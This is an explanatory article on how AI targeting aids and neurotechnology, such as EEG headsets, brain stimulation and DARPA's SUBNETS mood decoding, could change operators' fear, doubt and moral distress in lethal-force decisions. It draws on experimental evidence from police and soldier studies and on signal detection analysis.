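# AI and neurotechnology that alter operators' emotions in decisions to use lethal force

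## What does it mean to change emotion inside a military decision loop?

Armed forces use AI to find and rank targets, and many rely on a person to check the result before they use lethal force. Fear, doubt and distress can impair that person's judgment, but they can also make the person look again or refuse. Neurotechnology, meaning devices that record, alter or connect to the nervous system, can change these emotions, and so can the design of the software that presents the target. Nobody has publicly shown a weapon system in service that regulates its operator's emotions, so much of the subject consists of laboratory results, proposals and concerns.

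In a hypothetical case, an analyst on a night shift is watching video of a pickup truck. An AI system has matched the truck to a wanted man and proposes a strike, with a confidence score of 0.91. She has one minute before the truck reaches a town. Her headset measures her brain activity through the scalp and, when it detects signs of anxiety, applies a weak current that calms her. Twenty seconds in, the driver stops for a passenger who looks small enough to be a child. She feels uneasy. The headset detects this and applies the current, her unease fades, and she approves the strike.

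The headset may have helped the analyst. Panic might have kept her from reading the picture, and a calm second look might have shown an armed adult. Or her unease may have been the only thing that would have made her ask for another minute. In that case, the device removed her reason for checking, and her second look was only a formality. An observer could not tell which of these happened, and the analyst might not be able to either.

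### From detection to strike

Her minute is one part of a decision loop, the repeated sequence of sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting that leads to a use of force. Soldiers often call it the kill chain. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, uses a common six-step version: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. For the truck, the steps would run roughly like this:

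1. **Find.** Sensors and software pick the truck out of the traffic. An analyst can throw the detection out as a mistake.
2. **Fix.** Analysts and software establish where the truck is and who is probably in it. Someone can ask for a second source.
3. **Track.** The cameras stay on it. A person watching can notice that something has changed, such as a new passenger.
4. **Target.** Staff choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and take legal advice, and someone with the authority approves or vetoes the strike.
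5. **Engage.** A crew, or the weapon itself, carries out the attack. Whether anyone can still abort depends on the weapon.
6. **Assess.** Analysts judge the result. They are too late to stop this strike, but what they find can stop the next one.

Here, "operator" means anyone in the chain who selects, approves, carries out or can stop an attack. The Pentagon defines the term more narrowly, as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system" (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2023). That definition would leave out many analysts and legal advisers whose state of mind affects the outcome.

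An illustrative scenario in the Cove article shows how much analysts can shape a commander's decision. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise an AI-recommended strike, and the legal officer has thirty of those seconds. An intelligence cell from a partner country, whose members the commander has never met, has spent sixteen hours building a picture of the target's habits. These analysts have done most of the interpreting before the commander sees the screen. A device that dulled their doubt could therefore matter as much as one worn by the commander, and it would be harder to notice.

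Time pressure is growing. At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move too fast for people to authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In April, the Pentagon had approved a revised targeting doctrine that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets, according to Bloomberg's account of internal documents, cited in Amoussou (2026), *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*.

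### Approving an attack and supervising one

The analyst in the imagined case works with a decision aid, an AI system that proposes or ranks targets or actions and leaves a person to approve them. She is "in the loop" because nothing happens until she agrees. A person "on the loop" supervises and can override a system that selects and attacks targets by itself.

The governing US policy, Directive 3000.09, sorts weapons by who selects the target. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the latest revision, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. Autonomous weapons include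 operator-supervised ones, which DefenseScoop (2023), quoting the directive, describes as designed to let operators override them. These are the 2023 definitions. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an updated version within 90 days, and that a Senate provision would write the existing policy into law.

How an operator's emotions affect a strike depends on what happens when she does nothing. If an analyst has one minute to approve a strike on a truck, hesitating out of fear or doubt protects the people inside, because the strike can't happen without her approval. If she is supervising a system that will strike unless she intervenes, the same hesitation lets the strike go ahead, and her doubt helps only if it is strong and quick enough to make her act. So there is no general answer to whether a calmer operator is safer, even before anyone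 measures how calm affects judgment.

The same weapon can be used with different degrees of human control. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius drone, which its maker, Anduril, has marketed as having an operator on the loop. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive described a stricter practice in which the operator makes the final decision on each target. How much an operator's doubt can affect the decision therefore depends on procedure as well as engineering.

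Approval can also become outdated before an attack takes place. In a hypothetical scenario from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one. Whatever the commander felt when approving the attack was a response to a situation that no longer exists.

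### Fear, doubt, moral distress and moral injury

People use these words loosely, and the differences matter because each state arises at a different point in the loop.

Fear is the response to a perceived threat. A helicopter pilot may fear being shot down. An analyst far from the fighting is physically safe, but she can fear for troops near the target or fear being blamed for a mistake. Operators feel fear mostly before and during the use of force.

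Doubt is low confidence in one's own judgment, and it is at least as much an assessment as a feeling. It is the state closest to the check itself, because it gives a person a reason to look again, wait or refuse. Doubt is useful almost entirely before the act, since once the weapon is on its way, it can change the outcome only if somebody can still call the weapon off.

Moral distress is the painful sense of taking part in something wrong or morally doubtful. It can start when the proposal appears on the screen, grow stronger during the strike and persist afterwards. The analyst might feel it even if she is certain that the man in the truck is the right man and that the law permits the strike.

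Moral injury is lasting psychological harm from having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something one believes is wrong. Because it comes after the act that caused it, it cannot restrain that act, though an operator may carry it into later decisions. In the Cove scenario, the strike goes as planned, but the commander keeps thinking about it for six months, asking what standard governed the decision. The commander has lasting doubts, but calling them moral injury would require knowing that the commander had come to see something in the episode as wrong and had suffered lasting harm.

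An intervention's effects depend on its timing. Therapy that relieves moral injury a year after a decision does not change that decision. A device that numbs distress at the moment of approval to prevent the same injury also alters the decision, even if its designers did not intend that. The term "emotion modulation" covers both, because it includes any effect of technology, deliberate or not, that raises, lowers or reshapes an operator's emotion during or around a decision.

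### Sensing, stimulating, interfacing

Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025), in *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, a primer for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), sort neurotechnologies by what they do. Sensing means recording brain or nerve activity. Electroencephalography (EEG), the most portable common method, picks up electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Functional magnetic resonance imaging infers brain activity from blood oxygen but needs a large scanner. Stimulation means delivering electricity, light, ultrasound or magnetic pulses to nerve tissue to regulate its activity. It is one form of neuromodulation, which also includes drugs. Interfacing means linking the nervous system directly to an outside device. A brain-computer interface may carry signals out of the brain, into it, or both ways.

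A closed-loop system measures a state, compares it with a target and adjusts its intervention to reduce the difference, whereas a device that only stimulates delivers a preset dose. In a simple design, the analyst's headset would repeatedly estimate her anxiety, subtract the permitted level and set the current in proportion to the difference. Someone has to choose that permitted level. Because the device responds only to how anxious she is, it could make the same correction whether she is uneasy about a small passenger or an angry supervisor.

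In *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, Kamieński notes that doctors already use implanted closed-loop devices to treat epilepsy, Parkinson's disease and some depression. He worries that a military version would work below awareness. People usually feel what caffeine does to them, but the wearer of such a device might not know when it had intervened or what it had inferred. He argues this from how the technology works and has not tested it on soldiers. If he is right, the analyst could not correct for the headset's influence.

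Neurofeedback also uses a live measurement, but people learn to adjust their brain activity themselves. The device shows them a measure of that activity or rewards them for changing it.

### Three routes to an operator's emotions

The most direct way to change an operator's emotions is to act on the body or brain with drugs or stimulation. Kamieński (2026) writes in *All Too Quiet on the Western Neuroenhancement Front* that US forces have used amphetamines since the Second World War, and that some aircrews still have access to "go-pills" against fatigue, with modafinil replacing dextroamphetamine in 2017. These drugs are meant to keep people awake, but a change in fear or confidence would still count as emotion modulation, even as a side effect.

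A decision aid can change an operator's emotions without acting directly on the nervous system. Its designers choose whether the analyst sees a match score of 0.91 or a list of reasons the match might be wrong. They also decide whether a countdown appears on the screen, how sharply people appear in the image, and whether refusing takes one click or a written justification. Any of these choices could raise or lower the analyst's doubt, even if the designers intend no emotional effect. They may also increase automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself.

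The remaining route is to monitor the operator and adapt. Mantellassi and Madziwa describe continuous neuroimaging that would detect cognitive or emotional strain early enough for rest, stimulation or a change of task. An adaptive system may use the methods of the other two routes, by switching on a current or simplifying a display, but it may also replace the operator, which neither of them does. Suppose the system detected the analyst's unease and reassigned the truck to a calmer colleague. No one's emotions would have changed, but the unease would have been removed from the decision loop, just as it would if a current had suppressed it.

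### How far things have gone

UNIDIR's primer says that military neurotechnology "is still in its very early stages", with much of the research confined to laboratories in a few countries. It finds the neuroimaging methods for detecting strain too expensive and too hard to carry for much operational use yet. It calls the remote regulation of soldiers' emotional states by commanders, through brain-computer interfaces, "one of the more speculative applications".

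Evidence from 2026 changes that assessment only slightly. In February Kamieński wrote that neuroenhancement "has not yet advanced to military applications", and that Chinese programmes had probably not reached deployment. He wants the United States to move faster, which gives him some reason to stress how little it has fielded, but his account agrees with UNIDIR's. One of his examples is a prototype helmet from about 2010, funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency, that used ultrasound to increase alertness, relieve pain and reduce stress. Neither it nor similar designs went on to development.

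The advances so far have been in sensing. *AI-powered military neurotech* (Sternstein, January 2026) reports a $1.2 million project in which the US Air Force and the start-up Neurable are studying whether EEG headsets can track service members' cognitive fitness. The headset would alert wearers to significant changes in their brain signals and let them decide how to respond. Neurable expects to finish development within two years. The project's stated concerns are performance, workload and fatigue, but EEG data can also reveal a range of emotions, according to the article, so moving from tracking tiredness to tracking distress may be easier than the project's aims suggest. NextGen Defense, a trade publication, describes a medical use, in which soldiers wear sensors that look for the effects of explosions on the brain during breaching training. An Air Force doctrine page, *AFD35 Discovery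 Navigation*, lists "neuro-adaptive systems" to augment command and control, but only as a topic to explore.

AI decision aids are much further along than neurotechnology. Just Security cites the 2026 war in Iran as a case where AI was already automating or advising on parts of the kill chain that come before and after aiming a weapon. The analyst's headset is still hypothetical, but software that proposes targets to people like her is in use, and its effects on their doubt do not depend on advances in neuroscience.

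## What do fear, doubt and moral distress do for decisions to kill?

If a device removes an analyst's unease before she approves a strike, the loss matters only if the unease was useful. Some writers on military ethics hold that emotions restrain violence and help people recognize what is valuable. Others hold that fear, anger and the wish for revenge cause much of the unlawful killing in war, so soldiers who felt less would behave better. The evidence supports parts of both views, largely because they concern different emotions.

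### Emotion as a restraint

Van Diggelen, Metcalfe and colleagues (2023) argue in *Role of emotions in responsible military AI* that everyone in the decision chain needs "an appropriate level of emotional involvement". They hold that a person's emotions reflect their values as they apply to the problem at hand. On this account, when the analyst sees a passenger who might be a child, her unease registers how terrible a mistake would be, perhaps before she has put the thought into words. The AI system's match score measures how well the truck fits a wanted man but doesn't account for the harm a mistake would do.

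Wilson (2025) makes a similar legal argument in *AI, war and (in)humanity*, a post on the humanitarian law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. She argues that emotions prompt empathy and caution, and so provide "an important check on violence" where the rules on telling fighters from civilians are hard to apply. She accepts that emotions also lead to revenge killings, but she doesn't think that reducing the human role in the decision would solve this. She draws on a 2014 article by Valerie Morkevicius, who attributes restraint to an awareness that life is fragile, which makes people treat killing as morally serious, "at least on our better days". That qualification is a large concession, because armed forces also have to plan for times when this awareness doesn't restrain people.

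Fewer writers defend fear. Syse and Cook (2023), in *Robotic Virtue, Military Ethics Education, and the Need for Proper Storytellers*, discuss how fear can help people understand what is at stake when armed forces adopt AI weapons. A person can feel that kind of fear in an office, away from any danger. It is quite different from a soldier's fear of dying in the next minute, so defending it does not also defend the soldier's fear.

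### Arkin's case for feeling less

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, takes the opposing view. He compares robots with soldiers as they actually behave, not as they are supposed to behave. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target, even if it is destroyed as a result. Engineers can build it without the anger and fear that cloud human judgment. It also need not be prone to "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to a story they already believe.

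Arkin's example of scenario fulfilment is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew took the plane for an attacking fighter. Crew members reported that it was descending towards them, although the ship's system recorded it climbing. Arkin expects robots to behave more ethically than people, though not perfectly, and he thinks the likely saving in civilian lives justifies the research.

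Arkin argues for replacing the soldier, and his argument does not transfer easily to a soldier calmed by a device. A calmer operator still wants to live and may still believe the wrong story about the truck. Arkin also wants explicit ethical limits built into his robot's software, which a headset that lowers anxiety does not provide. The problems he had yet to solve include how the robot could adapt its limits and behaviour after it breaks a norm, using "reflective and affective processing", where "affective" means emotional. Guilt helps people make such changes, so even Arkin's robot would need a partial substitute for feeling.

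Some of his own material also points the other way. He borrows a list of twelve reasons why people kill civilians in war. It includes revenge, but also profit, strategic usefulness and killing people who might take up arms later. A commander can act on any of the last three while calm. He also worries about "numbed killing", in which distance and technology let attackers forget that they are killing human beings. If he is right that numbness makes killing easier, some feelings must hold people back from it.

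### Anxious police officers

The clearest experimental support for Arkin's side comes from a study of police. In *Shoot or don't shoot?*, Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012) tested 36 Dutch officers with life-size video of suspects who appeared suddenly and either fired a gun or surrendered unarmed. Each officer took the test twice, once with a cannon that shot small plastic bullets at them and once with it switched off.

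The officers shot about 18% of surrendering suspects when the cannon was on, compared with about 12% when it was off, according to *The Anxiety Bias*, a summary of the experiment in a newsletter on police tactics. Each officer faced 48 trials per condition, and the cannon hit each of them five to seven times. When it was on, they also fired at armed suspects slightly faster, after 467 milliseconds instead of 493, and somewhat less accurately.

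In a study of twenty officers wearing eye trackers, anxiety barely changed where they looked. When they shot a surrendering suspect, they fired about 100 milliseconds sooner than when they correctly shot an armed one, so they were probably not waiting to see a weapon. The researchers concluded that anxious officers acted more on their expectation of a threat and less on what was in front of them.

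This is good evidence about people who are in danger and have half a second to act, but weaker evidence about an analyst who is physically safe and has a minute. A related experiment, *Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior*, suggests that the form of the response matters too. Officers faced an approaching suspect who carried either a plastic knife or a more frightening electrical one. The electrical knife made them respond earlier when they actually fired, but not when they only said that they would shoot. Approving a strike on a screen could resemble either response, and these experiments don't show which.

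Training can also keep fear from impairing accuracy without removing the fear itself. In *Training with anxiety*, Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011) had 27 officers practise shooting, some against an opponent who fired coloured soap cartridges back and some without that pressure. Before training, anxiety made both groups less accurate. Afterwards, it no longer did so for those who had practised while anxious. However, the study measured accuracy, not the choice of whom to shoot.

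### Readiness to strike and the ability to tell scenes apart

An operator can make more mistakes because she has become more inclined to strike or worse at telling hostile scenes from civilian ones. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two causes.

Suppose an operator views 100 scenes, 20 hostile and 80 civilian. Each scene gives her an overall impression of threat, which the theory treats as a number. The numbers for civilian scenes form a bell curve around an average of 0, and those for hostile scenes form a bell curve with the same spread around a higher average. The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"), and here it is 1.5. The curves overlap, so some civilians look threatening and some fighters look harmless. The operator strikes whenever her impression exceeds a threshold.

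If the threshold is 0.75, halfway between the averages, a hostile scene exceeds it with probability Φ(1.5 − 0.75) = Φ(0.75) ≈ 0.773, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A civilian scene exceeds it with probability 1 − Φ(0.75) ≈ 0.227. On average she strikes 20 × 0.773 ≈ 15.5 hostile scenes and 80 × 0.227 ≈ 18 civilian ones. She judges 77% of scenes correctly, but more than half of her strikes hit civilians because civilian scenes are four times as common as hostile ones.

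| Threshold | Hostile scenes struck (of 20) | Civilian scenes struck (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 17.9 | 32 |
| 0.75 | 15.5 | 18 |
| 1.25 | 12 | 8.5 |

Moving the threshold always reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Lowering it from 0.75 to 0.25 catches about 2.4 more hostile scenes but adds 14 strikes on civilians. Raising it to 1.25 avoids strikes on almost 10 civilian scenes but misses 3.5 more hostile ones.

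Raising d′, by contrast, can reduce both errors at once. An operator with a d′ of 2.0 and a threshold of 1.25 would strike 15.5 hostile scenes and 8.5 civilian ones. An operator with a d′ of 1.0 and a threshold of 0.25 would also strike 15.5 hostile scenes, but 32 civilian ones. A commander who counted only successful strikes would see no difference between them.

In the same example, one device could make one operator strike fewer civilian scenes and another strike more. If it brought everyone's threshold to 0.75 without affecting d′, a terrified soldier who started at 0.25 would strike 14 fewer, while an analyst whose unease had been holding her at 1.25 would strike about 10 more. Both would end up equally calm and equally good at the task.

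In these terms, Nieuwenhuys and colleagues found that the threshold shifted. If the officers' ability to tell suspects apart stayed the same, the rise from 12% to 18% means the threshold fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

Soldiers have not shown the same shift consistently. *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* (Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on 79 American soldiers, all men. Figures in camouflage walked towards them in a virtual environment, and they had to shoot enemies and let friendly troops pass. In one session a belt gave them an electric shock for each error, and in the other it only vibrated. The researchers calculated d′ as z(hits) − z(false alarms), where a false alarm means shooting a friendly figure and z turns a rate into standard deviations. They calculated bias as −0.5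 × (z(hits) + z(false alarms)), where negative values mean a bias towards shooting. The operator in the worked example would score −0.5, 0 and 0.5 at her three thresholds.

The threat of shock changed neither measure detectably. Under threat, soldiers decided a little sooner, while the figure was farther away, and their average confidence fell from 3.8 to 3.3 on a five-point scale. So greater doubt did not come with greater caution here. Blurring the camouflage had a much larger effect, because uncertainty about the target made soldiers readier to shoot. They shot 11 or 12% of friendly figures when the patterns were clear and 27 to 29% when they were ambiguous.

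The lack of an effect from the shocks is weak evidence, because the belt may not have frightened many people. Heart rates rose during the shooting task, but the soldiers' ratings of their own anxiety stayed in the low range. Fear does not seem to consistently make people more or less likely to shoot. In earlier experiments that Cantelon and colleagues review, the threat of predictable shocks made people shoot more friendly figures, while the threat of unpredictable shocks made them better at holding back on simple tests of self-control.

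### Anger and mistreatment in Iraq

Laboratory experiments cannot reproduce months of combat, so Arkin relies on a survey. In August and September 2006, a US Army mental health team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. It was the first of these annual surveys to include questions about ethics. Among the soldiers, 37% said they had insulted or cursed at non-combatants, 13% that they had damaged property unnecessarily, and 6% that they had hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) reprint these figures in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*.

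In the findings that Arkin quotes, troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as those with low levels. *Training for Heat-of-the-Moment Thinking* notes that strong emotions also appear in the official reports on the death of Baha Mousa, an Iraqi who died in British custody, and on the conduct of Canadian troops in Somalia.

The survey doesn't show that anger caused the mistreatment. Troops who had seen heavy combat, or who screened positive for a mental health problem, were also nearly twice as likely to mistreat people, and these groups must overlap. Warner and colleagues point out that the survey team did not publish a systematic analysis that might have separated their effects. The answers were also self-reports. Most concerned insults, damage to property and blows, so they don't show how anger affects a decision to kill.

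In *Unethical Battlefield Conduct Reported by Soldiers Serving in the Iraq War*, Wilk, Bliese and colleagues (2013) found that aggression predicted unethical conduct much more strongly than post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) did, with regression weights of 0.30 and 0.04. Witnessing atrocities and taking part in fighting had weights between these, at 0.14 and 0.13. Aggression is already close to misconduct, so the weak result for PTSD, whose prominent symptoms include fear and distress, is more informative. Warner and colleagues likewise found that PTSD did not predict misconduct once they took combat experience into account. This evidence gives armed forces much more reason to worry about angry troops than to numb frightened or distressed ones.

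The 2006 survey also raises a problem for the view that emotion is a guide to value. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% thought all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. If emotions reflect a person's values, someone with little regard for non-combatants may feel no unease about the passenger in the truck.

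An ordinary training course seems to have improved soldiers' conduct. Warner and colleagues assessed sessions of 60 to 90 minutes in which unit leaders showed clips from war films and discussed them with their troops. Before the training, 13.6% of soldiers sampled from one brigade reported damaging property unnecessarily, compared with 5.0% of a second sample afterwards. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. Some of the change may have other causes, because there was no untrained comparison group and the surveys took place at different points in a 15-month tour. The sessions covered coping with stress as well as rules, so they may have worked partly through emotion, but without suppressing it.

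### Stanislav Petrov's doubt

The best-known case of useful doubt involves nuclear weapons. On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow. A new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were unusually tense because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, and he was right. The system had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile launches.

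In later interviews, Petrov said he had been far from certain, but he described both a gut feeling and reasons for doubting the warning. He thought a real first strike would surely involve more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing.

Petrov's case is weak evidence for keeping a human in the loop, though people often cite it for that purpose. An officer who dismissed every alarm would have made the same correct call that night. To tell whether Petrov showed good judgment or just had a very high threshold, we would also need to know what he would have done in a real attack. He gave his account years later, and it doesn't reveal whether his feeling or his reasons led to his decision. He was also responsible for reporting to his superiors, not for deciding whether to launch, and nobody knows what they would have done with a different report.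 The case is also famous because of how it ended. The Vincennes is an equally vivid example of a tense crew making the wrong call, and one case on each side can't show how often either outcome occurs.

Petrov's story illustrates how doubt can improve a decision without simply making refusal more likely. He had a second source, the ground radar, whose readings contradicted the satellite warning. In the worked example, suppose that doubt makes the operator take a second look, as informative as the first and independent of it. Averaging the two impressions raises her d′ from 1.5 to 1.5 × √2 ≈ 2.12. With the threshold again halfway between the averages, she makes fewer errors of both kinds, striking about 17 hostile scenes and 11.6 civilian ones, compared with 15.5 and 18 after a single look.

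How much a second look helps depends on how independent it is of the first. If the analyst replays the same blurred video, or asks the same AI system for another score, she may make the same mistake again. She also needs the time and authority to ask for a second look. The soldiers in Cantelon and colleagues' study had to either shoot or let the figure pass, and could not consult anyone, which may be one reason their lower confidence did not help them.

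### What "an appropriate level" could mean

The phrase that van Diggelen and colleagues use sounds like a setting on a dial. One way to read it is as the level of emotion that puts the operator's threshold in the right place. But the right place depends on how bad each kind of error is. The threshold that does the least total harm is

d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(civilian scenes ÷ hostile scenes) × (harm of a wrongful strike ÷ harm of a missed hostile scene)].

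With 80 civilian and 20 hostile scenes and a d′ of 1.5, a threshold of 0.75 is best only if missing a hostile scene is four times as bad as striking a civilian one. A threshold of 0.25 is best only if missing a hostile scene is about 8.5 times as bad, and a threshold of 1.25 only if it is about 1.9 times as bad. Someone who considered the two errors equally bad would set the threshold at about 1.67, striking 8.6 hostile scenes and 3.8 civilian ones. Choosing a ratio is a moral and legal judgment, and many people would reject trading the errors at a fixed rate. Even if people agreed on a rate, the best threshold would change with the proportion of hostile scenes, so a level of caution that suited a battle between armies would be too low for a busy road.

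The right level of anxiety could also mean the level at which an operator best tells scenes apart, but she may not set her threshold for striking correctly at that level. Mild anxiety might sharpen her attention and also make her too ready to strike, in which case no single level would serve both purposes. The officers in the cannon experiment were also less anxious by temperament than the general population, so a level that suited them might not suit others.

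The intensity of an emotion may be the wrong thing to measure. In November 2005, US Marines killed 24 Iraqi civilians in Haditha after a bomb killed one of their comrades. The University of Oxford's *One Minute in Haditha*, a lecture on neuroscience and military ethics, gives two accounts of what went wrong with the squad leader, Frank Wuterich. One is that he failed to control his emotions with reason. The other is that he responded with the wrong kind of emotion, and that people can be responsible for the kinds of emotion they habitually feel. If the second account is right, weakening his response would not have replaced it with a better one. *Empathy's Role in Military Meaning* makes the compatible point that soldiers will make moral mistakes if they rely on empathy alone or if they abandon it.

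Moral distress is harder than fear or doubt to treat simply as a control on an operator's willingness to kill. It may lead her to refuse a strike, but it can also be a fitting response to one that was lawful and that she would approve again. Some people would think less of an operator who felt nothing after killing someone, even if her decisions were just as accurate. Researchers have mostly studied moral distress as a burden on those who feel it. *Morele ervaringen in de krijgsmacht*, a study of Dutch veterans, found that having some freedom to decide how to act in morally ambivalent situations helps counter its harmful effects. This finding is useful for veterans' care, but it does not show how many wrongful strikes distress prevents.

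Finding the right level of emotion from experience would require records of what operators felt, which strikes were mistaken and which refusals let a real attacker go. Mistaken refusals are especially hard to count, because an analyst who lets a truck drive on may never learn who was in it.

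## What have DARPA and other military bodies funded, and what did it achieve?

A device that regulates an operator's emotions first needs some measure of them. The best-documented attempt to measure emotions from inside the brain is DARPA's Systems-Based Neurotechnology for Emerging Therapies (SUBNETS) programme, which began in 2014 and aimed to treat mental illness in service members and veterans. Its researchers estimated hospital patients' moods from electrodes implanted in their brains and, in separate experiments, improved mood with electric current. They did not study decisions to use force.

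### A medical programme

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place thin electrodes in the brain and connect them to an implanted stimulator. Doctors have used it successfully against Parkinson's disease, usually with a constant current. Its record in mental illness is mixed. In *Deep brain stimulation of the internal capsule enhances human cognitive control*, Widge, Zorowitz and colleagues (2019) counted five blinded trials that compared the stimulation with a sham treatment. Two met their main goal, two did not, and one was unpublished.

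DARPA hoped to do better by letting the patient's own brain activity guide the current. Its *Journey of Discovery Starts toward Understanding and Treating Networks of the Brain* (2014) announced a five-year plan for implants that would record brain activity, stimulate in near real time and adjust the treatment as the brain changed. A team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) would look for the circuits behind each patient's illness and try to retrain them, so that surgeons might eventually remove the device. A team at Massachusetts General Hospital would study traits that many illnesses share, such as heightened anxiety or inappropriate reactions to stimuli. The Massachusetts approach is more relevant to operators, because healthy people can also be anxious or react badly.

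DARPA's *SUBNETS* programme page lists post-traumatic stress, depression, anxiety, brain injury, addiction and chronic pain among the conditions to study. In *Breakthroughs Inspire Hope for Treating Intractable Mood Disorders* (2018), DARPA described its goal as keeping the brain healthy "within a normal range of emotions". Few people would object to that goal for a patient with crippling depression, but it is harder to apply to an operator about to approve a strike, because both fear and calm are normal in that situation.

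### How a decoder estimates mood

Sani and colleagues (2018), in *Mood variations decoded from multi-site intracranial human brain activity*, worked with seven epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains to locate their seizures. Over several days, the patients answered a mood questionnaire on a tablet. It had 24 questions, according to USC Viterbi's *Researchers Decode Mood from Human Brain Signals* (2018), and patients answered each by tapping one of seven buttons between a pair of words such as "depressed" and "happy". Each patient completed the questionnaire only about a dozen times, and finding seven suitable people took more than three years.

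Having so few mood reports makes it easy to build a decoder that only appears to work. Suppose the electrodes produce 100 signals and the patient has made 12 reports. A formula with a separate adjustable weight for each signal can match all 12 reports exactly, but it could also match 12 random numbers, so the perfect fit is not evidence that the formula can decode mood.

To deal with this, the researchers used an algorithm that searched for a small set of brain regions that best predicted mood, summarized the activity there in a few numbers, and related only those numbers to the reports.

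Combining signals also reduces noise. Suppose a drop in mood raises the reading at each of 25 sites by 1 unit, while random noise at each site has a standard deviation of 3. At any single site, the noise hides the change. If the noise is independent from site to site, averaging all 25 readings cuts its standard deviation to 3/√25 = 0.6, and the change becomes visible. In a real brain, sites share some of their noise and respond to mood in different ways, so the algorithm has to learn how much weight to give each site.

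To test the decoder, the researchers held back one report, built the model from the others and predicted the missing report from brain signals alone. They repeated this for every report. The decoder predicted mood in all seven patients, using signals from limbic regions, which earlier brain imaging had linked to emotion.

This falls well short of reading an operator's feelings. The researchers had to fit a separate model to each patient's own reports, so if a patient misjudged her mood, her decoder would have reproduced the error. They also tracked changes in mood over days, whereas an analyst's unease about a passenger may last a few seconds and is about something in particular.

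Other researchers have come closer to that kind of reaction. *Invasive neurophysiology and whole brain connectomics for neural decoding* describes decoders trained on data from eight patients with severe depression, who looked at pleasant, unpleasant and neutral pictures for one second each. These patients only watched, whereas an analyst has to decide what to do about an image. In *Intracerebral mechanisms explaining the impact of incidental feedback on mood state*, researchers did study decisions, looking for traces of mood at 3,154 recording sites in 30 patients in the seconds before each patient saw a risky choice.

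### Improving mood with current

The UCSF team published two more SUBNETS results in late 2018. In one, they linked low mood to activity in the amygdala and hippocampus, regions associated with negative emotion and memory. They found this link in people prone to anxiety, but it was absent in eight other participants with low anxiety.

In the other study, the team stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes. DARPA reports that participants with moderate to severe depression quickly felt better, and that stronger stimulation had a larger effect. Their speech sped up to a normal pace, and they showed no signs of mania. Participants without depression felt no change. The researchers concluded that the stimulation restores a normal mood by suppressing abnormal activity in mood circuits.

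If they are right, this treatment would do little to a healthy operator's mood. But people who already feel well have little room to improve on a mood scale, so the researchers could have missed a small effect. The experiment also didn't test fear or doubt, which stimulation might change even in a contented person whose mood stayed the same. *Brain Stimulation of Novel Target Improves Depression* (Brooks, 2018) reports that Helen Mayberg, a neurologist at Mount Sinai in New York, urged caution in interpreting the data.

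In this study, the researchers set the current themselves, without using the mood decoder. As SUBNETS approached its last year, its teams could estimate mood and could improve it in depressed people, but they had not combined the two in a working treatment. To do so, they also needed to know how a given current changes brain activity and, in turn, mood, a problem that Sani and colleagues considered as critical as decoding.

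### Overriding a habit

Researchers at Massachusetts General studied cognitive control, the ability to override an automatic response when the situation calls for a different one. An analyst who has approved forty correct proposals in a row may need it to avoid approving the forty-first automatically.

Widge and colleagues tested 14 patients, 12 with depression and two with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who already had stimulators for treatment. The patients saw three digits and pressed a key to identify the one that differed, while ignoring an emotional picture behind the digits. In the harder trials, the digit's position suggested the wrong key, and patients took 224 milliseconds longer on average.

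In the digit task, patients responded 34 milliseconds faster with the current on, and their error rate barely differed, at 1.74% with the current on and 1.69% with it off. In another task, they chose between easy work for a small reward and hard work for a larger but uncertain one, and the current slowed their choices by a median of 66 milliseconds. The researchers took this as a sign of more deliberation, which would mean that impulsiveness did not explain the faster responses in the digit task.

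A gain of 34 milliseconds hardly matters to someone who has a minute to decide, and the experiment may overstate the current's effect. The patients had received stimulation for between six months and seven years. The researchers tested them with it on, then again at least an hour after switching it off. Widge and colleagues expected withdrawing the patients' usual treatment to cause a rebound that would enlarge the difference. Everyone involved also knew when the current was on. The results did not suggest that the current weakened the effect of the emotional pictures.

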